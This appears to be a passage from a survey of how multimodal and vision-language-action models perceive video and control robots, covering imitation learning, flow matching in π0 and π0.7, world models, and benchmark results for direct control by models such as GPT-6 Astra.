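A model may accept three hours of video without being able to follow it. One problem is limited input length. Gemini Robotics ER 2 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, or a little over eight minutes of video at 15,360 tokens a minute. A home robot working for an afternoon would have to discard or summarise most of what it saw.

Newer models are much better at finding things in very long inputs, at least in text. In one OpenAI test, the model has to find the right one of eight similar passages in an input of half a million to a million tokens. Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8%. But better memory doesn't help when an event in a sampled video falls between two frames, because the model never receives it.

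Models also have trouble relating events across recordings. This skill would let a viewer who saw a colleague put keys in a drawer in one clip know where to look for them in the next. On the two types of question in *MMSI-Video-Bench* that require several clips, o3 scored 44.1% and 34.3%, while people scored 94.4% and 92.0%.

Gaps between frames also matter when models use computers. The models in *OSWorld 2.0* saw only screenshots, with a three-second pause after each action. In six of the tasks, including one with a moving pop-up on a booking page, the screen keeps changing, so a button may have moved by the time the model clicks.

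### What small children can do

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested visual skills that need hardly any language or knowledge. Its 388 items include finding two identical shapes, following a line through a tangle, and counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults made no mistakes counting blocks, and no model scored above 20.5% on that task.

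Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a shorter, 20-item version. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher but was still about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school and the test was short, so the comparisons with specific ages are weaker evidence than the gap between the models and the adults.

Gemini 3 Pro failed on a picture of three tangled lines connecting a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. It described each line's path in words, took a wrong turn where two lines crossed, and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Chen and colleagues think models fail because they compress shapes into descriptions, and words are too imprecise to capture the exact path of a curve.

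Their follow-up suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They gave image generators a version of the test that is answered by drawing, for example by tracing a path through a maze. The generators didn't have to put their answers into words, but the best one still got 18.3% overall and solved none of the mazes.

Young children also know roughly what will happen when someone pushes a tower of blocks. Physics-IQ tests this in video generators by showing them the start of a filmed experiment and comparing their continuation with the real footage. When the test came out, *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) found that models' understanding was "severely limited" and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found problems in the benchmark and revised 57.6% of its samples, which reversed the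 order of roughly a quarter of all pairs among six ranked models. Older rankings of generators' understanding of physics are therefore unreliable.

Models that answer questions about video also do badly on physical events. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) tested 27 of them on how objects move and what people are trying to do. The best commercial model scored 33 points below the human average. The human answers came from annotators who worked on the benchmark, which may have given them an advantage.

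### Are the gaps closing?

Multimodal models are improving quickly on screens and documents. On the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.4% and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 72.7% in November 2025, according to a copy of Google's figures in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). Astra scored 92.7% ten months later.

Some of that rise may come from different test conditions. Google reports 3.5% for GPT-5.1, while LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro* lists GPT-5.2, the next version, at 86.3%. That is higher than the 76.9% OpenAI reports for the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol without tools. Accuracy is unlikely to rise that much in one version and then fall in a later one, so the settings must account for much of the difference. The safest comparison is between Sol and Astra in OpenAI's table, where the share of missed targets fell by about two-thirds.

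Other reading tests show similar jumps. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the chart-reading score rose from 44.8% with Fable 5.1 to 73.4% with Fable 5.2. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 for transcribing printed string quartets, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Progress on long computer tasks is also real but harder to measure. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work offline. On version 2.1 of the test, Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 and 79.5% for Astra, about seven points above Astra's 2.0 score even though the model is the same. Neither company's table includes the share of tasks completed in full, which in June was less than half the partial-credit score. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives no partial credit, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% by Anthropic's account, compared with 15.8% for Fable 5.

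The evidence is thinner for the skills that matter most in physical work:

| Test | People | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | No score | 72.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 92.7% (Astra) |
| *BabyVision* | 94.1% | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 68.5% (Kimi K2.6) |
| *MMSI-Video-Bench* | 96.4% | 37.3% (o3) | No score |

The later *BabyVision* result comes from LLM Stats' *BabyVision*, which doesn't describe the test conditions. If the result is comparable to the earlier one, the gap between models and adults shrank from 44 points to 26 within months. Kimi K2.6 is also older than Astra and Fable 5.2. The low spatial-layout scores all come from 2025 models, and given how fast *BabyVision* scores rose, the newest models could score much higher.

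## How is a multimodal model made to move a robot?

Given an image of a kitchen, Gemini Robotics ER 2 can output the words "pick up the mug". But an arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven numbers, updated dozens of times a second. Most developers train a policy to produce those numbers, using recordings of the movements they want.

### Copying recorded movements

The usual method is imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, joint angles and commands. Each moment of the recording becomes a training example that pairs the sensor readings with the operator's command. With enough examples, the trained model, called a policy, also produces suitable movements for scenes that resemble the recorded ones.

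Small errors can grow. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of the operator's path, the next picture looks slightly unfamiliar, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Flawless demonstrations don't help, because they never show how to recover. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes how the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence dealt with this problem. The company first trained a model on more than 10,000 hours of varied recordings, in which seven types of robot did 68 tasks with the usual slips and corrections. It then trained the model further on carefully chosen recordings of a single job. Simple jobs needed about five hours of these recordings, and the hardest needed 100 or more.

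People also do the same job in different ways. If half the operators reach around a kitchen tap on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise its average error will output the average of the two paths and drive the gripper into the tap.

### Movements as tokens

Developers take a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text on the web, and train it further on robot data until it outputs movements. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Its training includes many more objects and much more language than that of a policy trained only on robot recordings.

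*Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, as the first model to go by this name. Its developers divided each range of movement into small steps and gave each step a token, so the model could output movements the same way it outputs sentences. They trained it on both web data and robot data, which helped it handle objects and instructions missing from the robot data. Tokens also solve the problem of the tap, because the model can choose the left or right path without blending them.

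But controlling a robot with tokens is imprecise and slow. If 256 steps cover 40 centimetres, each step is about 1.6 millimetres, which is fine for picking up a mug but poor for handling a small screw. At 50 movements a second, a model that writes seven tokens per movement would have to write 350 tokens, one at a time, for each second of motion. Black and colleagues trained OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, on their own data. It did far worse than π0 at jobs such as clearing a table, even when π0 was trained for no more steps than OpenVLA. They attribute this to OpenVLA being unable to output a whole sequence of movements at once.

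### Flow matching

π0 generates 50 movements together, enough for one second on a robot that runs at 50 movements a second. It uses flow matching, a technique from image generation that turns random numbers into a usable output in several small steps.

To make a training example, the software takes a recorded sequence of movements, a, and a list of random numbers of the same length, ε. It picks a value τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

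a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network v receives the mixture, the value of τ and the observation o, which consists of the camera pictures, the joint angles and the instruction. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this error as small as possible:

‖v(a_τ, o, τ) − (a − ε)‖²

The difference a − ε is the straight route from the noise to the recorded movement, so the network learns which way the real movement lies from any half-noisy version of it. (Black and colleagues print the difference with the opposite sign, but their procedure for generating movements only works with a − ε.)

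Suppose a joint turns by 8 degrees in the recording and the random number is −2. At τ = 0.3, the mixture is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1. The correct output is 8 − (−2) = 10, and adding the remaining 70% of it to the mixture gives 1 + 7 = 8, the recorded turn.

When the robot is working, there is no recording to aim for. The software starts with pure noise and takes ten steps. In each step, it gets the network's estimate of the difference and adds a tenth of it. The small steps keep the gripper away from the tap. From pure noise, the first estimate points between the two paths, because either could be right, so a single large step would end at their average. After a few small steps, the mixture is closer to one path, and later estimates lead there.

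In π0, a small network called the action expert runs repeatedly to produce each sequence of actions. It has 300 million weights and is attached to a vision-language model with three billion, which processes the pictures only once per sequence.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs only five steps. During training, the large part of the model still learns to predict movements as tokens, which is more stable, and the action expert learns from the large part without changing that part's weights.

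The bigger change is that π0.7 can learn from bad recordings. The developers labelled recorded attempts with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so the model could learn to tell clumsy work from good work. When the robot is working, its instructions always specify quality 5 and no mistakes. The model did worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes when the developers left out either these labels or the recordings of earlier models' attempts.

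### From the plan to the motors

"Put the mug in the sink" requires several different movements, and a model large enough to plan them well is usually too slow to steer an arm. Many systems therefore have layers that run at different speeds. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), from the group Grid Robotics, calls them System 2, which interprets the request and plans, System 1, which supplies skills such as grasping, and System 0, which controls the body in real time. π0.7 adds a model that draws pictures of the intended result:

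| Part of a π0.7 robot | What it does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Writes the next subtask | When a new subtask is due |
| Image generator | Draws the intended result | For each new subtask, or after 4 seconds |
| Action policy | Generates 50 movements | Every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most robots |
| Motor controller | Moves the joints to their targets | New target 50 times a second on most robots |

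A legged robot also needs a balance controller, which typically runs hundreds of times a second because a humanoid that starts to tip has very little time to move a foot.

Suppose someone tells a π0.7 robot to put the mug in the sink. The planner takes the camera images as input and writes "pick up the mug". The image generator then produces a picture of what the cameras should show once the gripper has closed around the handle. The policy gets details from this picture that the words leave out, such as where to grip.

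The action policy receives the drawn pictures, the text, the joint angles and up to four camera views, each with a few frames from the last several seconds. It generates 50 targets for the joints, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25. For each target, a simple controller drives a joint harder the further it has to go and damps the motion to prevent overshoot. Meanwhile, the policy takes in new camera images and computes the next 50 targets. If the mug slides, the arm can begin to correct its course within about half a second. Because the computation takes time, the developers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training to keep the motion smooth.

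Once the gripper has the mug, the planner writes "put the mug in the sink" and the image generator draws the mug in the sink. The cycle continues until the gripper lets go.

The planner also has to detect when a step has failed. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of a grasping program that returns a success signal even though the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. A planner that checks the camera image can have the robot try again from another side instead of moving to the sink with an empty gripper.

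In Google's system, ER 2 monitors how a task is going. It now looks for failures in live video instead of still pictures, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that in Google's tests, ER 2 identified the moment to stop or finish an action with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It was much worse at judging how far a task had progressed, choosing the correct band out of five 57.4% of the time. A one-second error matters much more when the robot is filling a mug with water than when the mug is already standing in the sink.

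Some systems in 2026 leave out the trained policy and have a general-purpose model choose each motion target itself. The next section covers these systems.

### Predicting the result of a movement

A VLA learns which movement usually follows a given picture, but it doesn't have to learn what that movement will do to the mug. A world model learns this by predicting the next scene from the present scene and an action.

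*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) uses such predictions to choose movements. Its model predicts the features that a vision encoder extracts from a scene, so it doesn't have to reproduce every pixel of the worktop. The user supplies a photograph of the goal, such as the mug in the sink. The software tries many sequences of movements inside the model, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the photograph, and generates variations on them. It repeats this search as the robot moves, so the robot needs no policy trained for that task.

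On a real arm, larger versions of RoboJEPA were better at grasping, lifting and placing objects. Only models with at least two billion weights kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. But the method is awkward for household use because someone has to provide a picture of the finished job.

World-action models predict future images together with the movements that lead to them. Developers usually build them from video generators, which have learned how things move from huge numbers of clips. Nvidia's DreamZero generates the video and the movements in one network over many steps. Nvidia's Cosmos Policy also adapts a video generator, which produces movements the same way it produces frames. Generating video takes a lot of computation, which is a serious drawback when a robot arm needs its next command quickly.

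Newer designs run the video generator for only one step and pass its unfinished prediction to a smaller network that produces the movements. This prediction already contains information about where the robot is going, though it would be useless as a video. In *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) improved this information with FRED, a method that trains the generator to make its internal representation of a predicted future resemble the one it forms from the real future frames.

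In tests on real robots in unfamiliar surroundings, FRED succeeded in 38.9% of attempts when the instructions used verbs absent from the training data, compared with 11.1% for a competing world-action model. In another experiment, on tasks that appeared in videos of people but not in any of its robot recordings, FRED succeeded 50% of the time and its best competitor 10.7%. Robots can evidently learn something new from videos of people, but one that fails half the time would be of little use in a kitchen.

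### Why acrobatics came before housework

Humanoid robots could run and perform kung-fu routines before they could reliably tie a bin bag. Much of their skill at running and kung-fu comes from training in simulation. A policy controls many virtual copies of a robot, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat movements that scored well. Simulated falls don't damage a robot, and a computer can run huge numbers of attempts in seconds.

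This works well for walking because the simulation can be quite accurate. Engineers know the weight of each limb and the strength of each motor, and most floors are hard and flat. It is also easy to score a robot for staying upright or matching a recorded human movement. Handling objects involves many more unknowns. A shirt folds differently each time, and the robot doesn't know in advance how slippery a wet mug is or how tightly a plumber fastened a joint. Touch would help. People can find a single grain of sand by touch, but the robotics researcher Ludovic Righetti told Hindustan Times that robot hands cannot match the sensitivity of human ones.

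Even the acrobatics are less impressive than they look. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. The robot performs its routine without seeing its surroundings, so it falls when it meets an unexpected kerb, wall or child. Developers can add random kerbs to the simulation, but they have to think of each hazard in advance.

A world model can provide a messier place to practise, and the driverless-car companies Wayve and Waymo already train their systems this way. Google DeepMind took a related approach for its newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, using the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to create thousands of simulations from real camera data, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. But world models are unreliable in situations unlike their training data, so developers still need recordings of the real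 world.

A controller that moves skilfully but has no vision can be very useful as the lowest layer of a robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes humanoid controllers that learn to follow large collections of recorded human movements and then carry out the motions that a higher layer specifies. Such a controller doesn't have to recognise a kerb as long as the layer above detects it in time.

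### What the companies report

Most performance figures for the leading robot models come from the companies that built them, which also chose the tasks. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) points out that robotics has no widely accepted benchmarks, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the claims.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July as its first model to control a humanoid's whole body. In its example, the humanoid Apollo 2 receives a request to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, walks to the table and picks the can up. Innovation Post lists the company's results:

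| Robot | Task | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo with Sharpa hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
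| | Assemble sets of tools | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The model did best with simple grippers, but those were also tested on different tasks. The two light bulb results are a better comparison because the robot and the object were the same. Screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the robot first has to line up the thread. Google DeepMind acknowledges that handling objects with several fingers is still difficult, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

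Google claims that Gemini Robotics 2.5 has success rates 30–100% higher than the previous version's in laboratory tests and works 20–30% faster. Even a doubling would only raise the success rate for screwing in a bulb from 36% to 72%. UA.News also reports a 96% success rate for Apollo 2 humanoids assembling components in several Mercedes-Benz factories, but that work is repetitive, so the figure doesn't indicate how the robots would do in an unfamiliar house. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at DeepMind, says developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. The model also runs on cloud servers, which delays its responses.

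Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 matched the company's own specialised models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The model also controlled a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. It folded T-shirts with 80% success, about the same as experienced operators steering those arms through the job for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Other robots had provided plenty of folding data, so this is good evidence that the model can transfer a skill to a new body, but not that it can invent the skill.

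The company also presents loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as a new task. Exame reports that π0.7 succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% when people guided it. The Decoder doubts how new the task was. The training data included two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and others in which a different arm opened one and put a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence calls these "quite different" from the test but concedes that it can hardly be certain which tasks are new with so much data. Exame adds that the model cannot make toast from a single command and needs instructions for each step. Ai and colleagues say the spoken instructions can be used to train a planner, so that the robot can then do a coached task by itself.

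In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting other businesses train its latest models on their own recordings. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody in the cab. Almond, a robot maker, had an arm smoothing the edges of metal parts after four days of work with the service. The jobs have little in common, but the businesses took much the same approach. They recorded demonstrations, trained the model, tested it on the robot and used its failures to decide what to record next. Starting with a general model reduces the data needed for a new job, but people still have to train the model to do that job.

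## Can a general-purpose model control a robot without robot training?

In 2026, general-purpose models began to control robot arms without a trained robot policy in between. GPT-6 Astra can now pick up and stack ordinary objects this way, but it is slow and expensive, and it usually fails at tasks that require precise contact, such as pushing a plug into a socket.

Steering a robot this way is called direct control. Suppose the task is to pick up a mug. The model receives the instruction, pictures from several cameras and the gripper's current position. It replies with a new position and angle for the gripper and how wide to open it. Conventional software uses geometry to calculate the joint angles that would put the gripper there, then moves the arm. The model then receives new pictures and picks the next target. A π0.7 robot usually gets 50 targets a second, whereas a robot under direct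 control may wait many seconds for one.

"Without robot training" means the researchers didn't train the model on robot data for their tests. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI included robot recordings in Astra's original training.

### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared four ways a model could control a robot: commanding every movement itself, writing a program that controlled the robot, training a policy by reinforcement learning, or supervising a policy that someone else had trained.

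The models mostly failed when they controlled a simulated arm directly, completing between 0% and 5.5% of attempts at kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. These rates are a best case, because the simulation paused while the model computed its next move. Newer models got further before failing. Claude Mythos Preview, which had the highest success rate, touched and grasped objects less often than Claude Opus 4.6 but made fewer mistakes.

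Legged robots were harder to control. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing one in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while models without extended reasoning issued one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A model can avoid this problem by writing a program to control the robot, since the finished program runs at full speed. Several models wrote programs that kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, the length of the test, but none got a simulated humanoid off the floor.

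In simple control games, nearly all the models did worse with a policy they had trained than with a program they had written. The exception was a pinball-like game, where only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy. To train a policy, a model has to design the practice environment and decide what to reward, and a mistake in either can ruin the result.

General-purpose models did far better when supervising an existing vision-language-action model (VLA) than when controlling the arm directly, but the VLA did better still with no supervisor. Interference from older models lost most of the VLA's performance, while the best recent ones reduced it only slightly. The strongest models did help with tasks the VLA could not do alone.

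In August 2025, Anthropic also had two teams of employees with no robotics expertise try to get a real robot dog to do various tasks. The team that could use Claude Opus 4.1 got more done, and did it faster (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch*). By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could steer the dog into position behind a beach ball but could not push the ball accurately enough to fetch it, according to Benzinga.

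### Astra against 40 trained policies

The evidence changed with Astra's release in September. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with a public leaderboard of trained policies. Astra had 50 attempts at each task, or 2,100 in all. It received a description of each task and how it was scored, but no ready-made commands such as "pick" or "place", which would have handled part of the robot control for it.

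Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts, more than any of the 40 public policies. The best of those, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.34%, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 in 6.91%. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, succeeded in only 0.88% with the same software as Astra, so the software doesn't explain Astra's result.

The average conceals large differences between the benchmark's five groups of tasks:

| Group of tasks | Astra | DM0.5 |
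|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra's overall lead depends on the open-ended group. Without it, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. RoboDojo has no demonstrations for the tasks in that group, according to the Joint Research Team's *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), so the trained policies had no examples of them to learn from. The comparison is therefore a good guide to which model handles unfamiliar requests better, but not to which is better at familiar tasks.

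Results on individual tasks show the same split. Astra succeeded 60% of the time at arranging numbers to form the largest possible number, compared with 4.7% for the best trained policy. At building a tower, Astra succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. In one attempt, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, Astra evidently understood what to do, because it picked the tile that matched its opponent's, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts. One trained policy completed it 90% of the time.

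The comparison favours Astra in two ways. The trained policies did not get the written task descriptions, and the leaderboard may not include the strongest policies. Its top ten includes π0.5 but not π0.7 or Google's Gemini Robotics 2.

Zhang and colleagues also interfered with the robot to see whether Astra would adapt. They used eight object-lifting set-ups that it could already handle. Astra still succeeded in all eight when they turned the camera pictures upside down. It succeeded in four when they reversed the directions of its coordinates without explaining the change, and in three when they shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 centimetres. In one of the reversed trials, Astra wrote that it had confused forward with back, and corrected itself. Eight attempts per condition are too few to measure success rates reliably, but the results suggest that Astra can use the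 outcome of one movement to choose the next.

On real arms, the same group had to stop testing because Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt.

### Depth, touch and demonstrations

Some of these failures may occur because ordinary camera images lack depth and touch information. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) supplied both and measured the difference.

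In the depth test, Astra attempted four demanding tasks ten times each with a simulated arm. It succeeded in 47.5% of attempts with pictures alone and 67.5% when it also had a map of the distance to every visible surface. Without the map, it once reached too far for a drawer handle and hit the corner of the cabinet. Astra can also estimate depth itself if it knows where the cameras are and how they are set up. In three examples, its estimates were off by an average of 2 to 4 centimetres, which is accurate enough to approach a mug but not to insert a plug.

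Touch made a bigger difference. On five tasks that depend on contact, such as inserting an HDMI connector, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras only. Its success rate rose to 30% when it also received images from the touch sensors, and to 50% when it received the forces as numbers in text. When the numbers showed that a connector was pressing against something, Astra could back off, adjust the angle and try again. With touch sensors alone, it succeeded only 16% of the time because it could not see where to go.

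Better sensing would therefore help but would not be enough, because half of the contact tasks still failed in the best condition. Zhou and colleagues also designed tasks that need little understanding but require the arm to turn and move in a coordinated way. Astra completed 11.1% of them.

The evidence conflicts on whether demonstrations help. Zhou and colleagues showed Astra a successful attempt at the same task in a slightly different scene. Its success rate rose from 64% to 86% when the demonstration included video frames, written steps and the recorded movements, but fell to 46% when it included only the first and last frames. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one demonstration for each of 34 RoboDojo tasks, and its success rate fell in both formats they tried. It dropped from 22.9% to 17.9% with pictures and gripper positions, and to 12.9% with a demonstration written out as text.

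Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new layout. They also point out that a demonstration adds little when the model already understands the task but fails to carry it out. This second explanation fits the difference between the studies fairly well, because Astra could already do most of Zhou's tasks and very few of Zhang's.

### Ten times as many steps

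The Joint Research Team used demonstrations much more thoroughly. Before the tests, Astra studied the recordings that developers would normally use to train a policy for the task. It then wrote a package of notes, reference movements, small programs and recovery procedures, which it consulted during each attempt. Its weights did not change. The team also let it take up to ten times as many steps as the benchmark normally allows.

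Under these conditions, Astra succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on RoboDojo. The extra steps helped most, roughly tripling the success rate, because Astra could often detect a failed grasp and try again. The precision tasks gained the most. Astra did worst on the open-ended group, where it had no demonstrations of the tasks themselves.

The 81.9% score is not comparable with the trained policies' scores because those policies had to finish within the normal limit. It also depends on the simulation pausing while Astra computes. Under RoboDojo's normal limits, which allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes per attempt. With the longer limit, an attempt took more than three hours on average.

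Even with all that time, Astra sometimes could not tell whether it had finished. In one task, it concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the peg had not gone through the handle. Other mistakes were permanent, as when a cup tipped over and the liquid spilled. Astra also undid its own work. After putting away a laptop and hanging headphones on a stand, it went back to straighten one earcup and pulled the headphones off.

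To test the effect of delays, the team built a simulated flat in which time kept passing while Astra reasoned. When told to make breakfast, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but it did so about 90 seconds too late and charred the egg. It left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It also kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, until the sink overflowed. These were a few selected episodes, so they do not show how common such problems are.

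Kitchens are difficult for other models too. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), an agent based on Google's Gemini controlled a simulated arm on a wheeled base and completed 22.1% of 240 attempts at kitchen tasks. It moved things from a cabinet to the counter in half of its attempts but never from the counter to a cabinet. It switched the microwave off in half of its attempts but never switched it on. Reaching into a confined space or pressing a particular button evidently needs more accuracy than the agent had.

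### From simulation to real robots

The Joint Research Team then tried Astra on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid, without giving it demonstrations. People wrote background information for it, such as the limits of each joint, and stood by with an emergency stop. Most trials had a time limit of one hour.

Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one arm, and succeeded in nine of 23 attempts to navigate and search with a wheeled robot. It tried to insert a plug 11 times, on three robots, and failed every time.

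Extra time had helped a lot in simulation but was much less useful on the physical robots. Two of the three plug attempts on one arm ended when the robot detected a collision and shut down. A robot hand reached 62 °C after repeated grasp attempts, and both attempts at collecting flowers ended because the torso overheated. The humanoid spent about 90% of each run standing still while Astra reasoned, and one trial of picking something up and dropping it took over an hour.

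The amount of human help also mattered. With one pair of multi-fingered hands, Astra failed all three attempts at a grasp. After someone wrote it a set of basic grasping movements, it succeeded three times out of three. A buyer of such a robot would need either an expert to write these movements for each new kind of hand or a model that can work them out.

Some of Astra's behaviour was resourceful. When it was asked to use two arms to put a flower in a vase, the hand holding the stem blocked its own camera's view of the opening. Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the vase, then put the flower in. A policy trained on recordings of people would be unlikely to learn this, because human operators usually look at the scene directly and have no reason to move a camera.

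Success rates in other real-robot tests vary widely. Zhou and colleagues report 40% success overall without demonstrations. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jia and colleagues got at least 80% on seven of eight task set-ups, including assembly, throwing at a target and folding towels. Jia's group also let Astra write and run programs to calculate its movements, and attempts took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. The success rates probably differ mainly because each group chose its own tasks.

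### Nine models on the same robot

Leet and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running nine models on one real two-armed robot. The models attempted six tasks from RoboDojo, such as stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe and capping a pen. Each model had 20 attempts per task in each setting tested and could make at most 40 movements per attempt.

The best models scored 45–48%, with Gemini 4 Argon first at 48.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 0.13 points behind. These scores include partial credit, so they are not success rates. A robot got 25% for putting one of three objects in the safe, and full marks also required closing the lid. An attempt kept credit for the furthest stage it reached, even if the robot later undid the work. Complete successes were fairly rare outside bowl stacking, which the five strongest models finished at least 70% of the time. In 180 attempts to stand up two bottles,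 the models got one bottle upright six times and never got both upright.

The difference between stronger and weaker models showed in how they handled bowls. Each bowl was too wide for the gripper to hold from both sides, so the robot had to pinch the rim. The rim was so thin that the gripper's reading looked the same whether it held the bowl or had closed on air. Stronger models lifted the bowl a little to check, while weaker ones often misread the sensor and wasted movements trying to grasp a bowl they already held.

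A copy of Astra graded every attempt from video. This is a weakness because Astra was also one of the models tested, and because the Center for AI Safety found that its own AI judge graded computer work far too generously. However, the copy of Astra did not rank Astra first.

Leet and colleagues also recorded how long each completed stage took and how much the model provider would charge for it. Multiplying the two gives the fee for an hour of operation, before the cost of the robot:

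| Model and setting | Stages per hour | Fee per stage | Fee per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, ultrafast service | 54.4 | $4.51 | about $245 |
| Astra, high effort | 31.5 | $1.67 | about $53 |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 35.5 | $1.22 | about $43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.1 | $0.97 | about $7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.4 | $0.38 | about $5 |

A stage is a small step, such as getting one more object into the safe. The fastest setting took a little over a minute per stage and cost $245 an hour. The cheapest cost about $5 an hour but took more than four minutes per stage. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest but was the slowest, and its long pauses sometimes left an arm holding an awkward position until a motor overheated.

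Between July and September, the best speed rose by a factor of 4.4 and the lowest fee per stage fell by a factor of 6.2, though no single model achieved both.

The best score also rose quickly, doubling every 53.9 days according to a curve that Leet and colleagues fitted to the record-setting models. That rate can't last, because it would take the score from 48% to past 100% in about eight weeks (log₂(100/48) ≈ 1.06 doublings, and 1.06 × 53.9 ≈ 57 days). Progress has to slow as the score nears 100%, and the remaining stages, such as standing up the second bottle, are the hardest for every model.

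The fit also covers only about three months and a few record-setting models. Argon counts as one of them by just 0.13 points. When the researchers resampled the attempts, Argon lost its record more than half the time, and in those cases the estimated doubling time fell to around 42 days. The safe conclusion is that the best models of September and October handled this robot much better than the best model of July.

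### Pairing Astra with a trained policy

Astra tends to choose the right action but fail to execute it, while trained policies tend to have the opposite problem. Several groups therefore combined Astra with π0.5, a trained policy.

Success depends heavily on how π0.5 and Astra share the work. On a set of RoboDojo tasks, the Joint Research Team measured a success rate of 6.91% for π0.5 alone and 15.56% for Astra alone. When Astra set the goals and π0.5 carried them out unsupervised, the rate was only 5.83%. It rose to 25.83% when π0.5 proposed movements and Astra could accept, change or reject them four at a time. Adding the packages that Astra had written from demonstrations raised it to 54.17% but used about seven times as many tokens.

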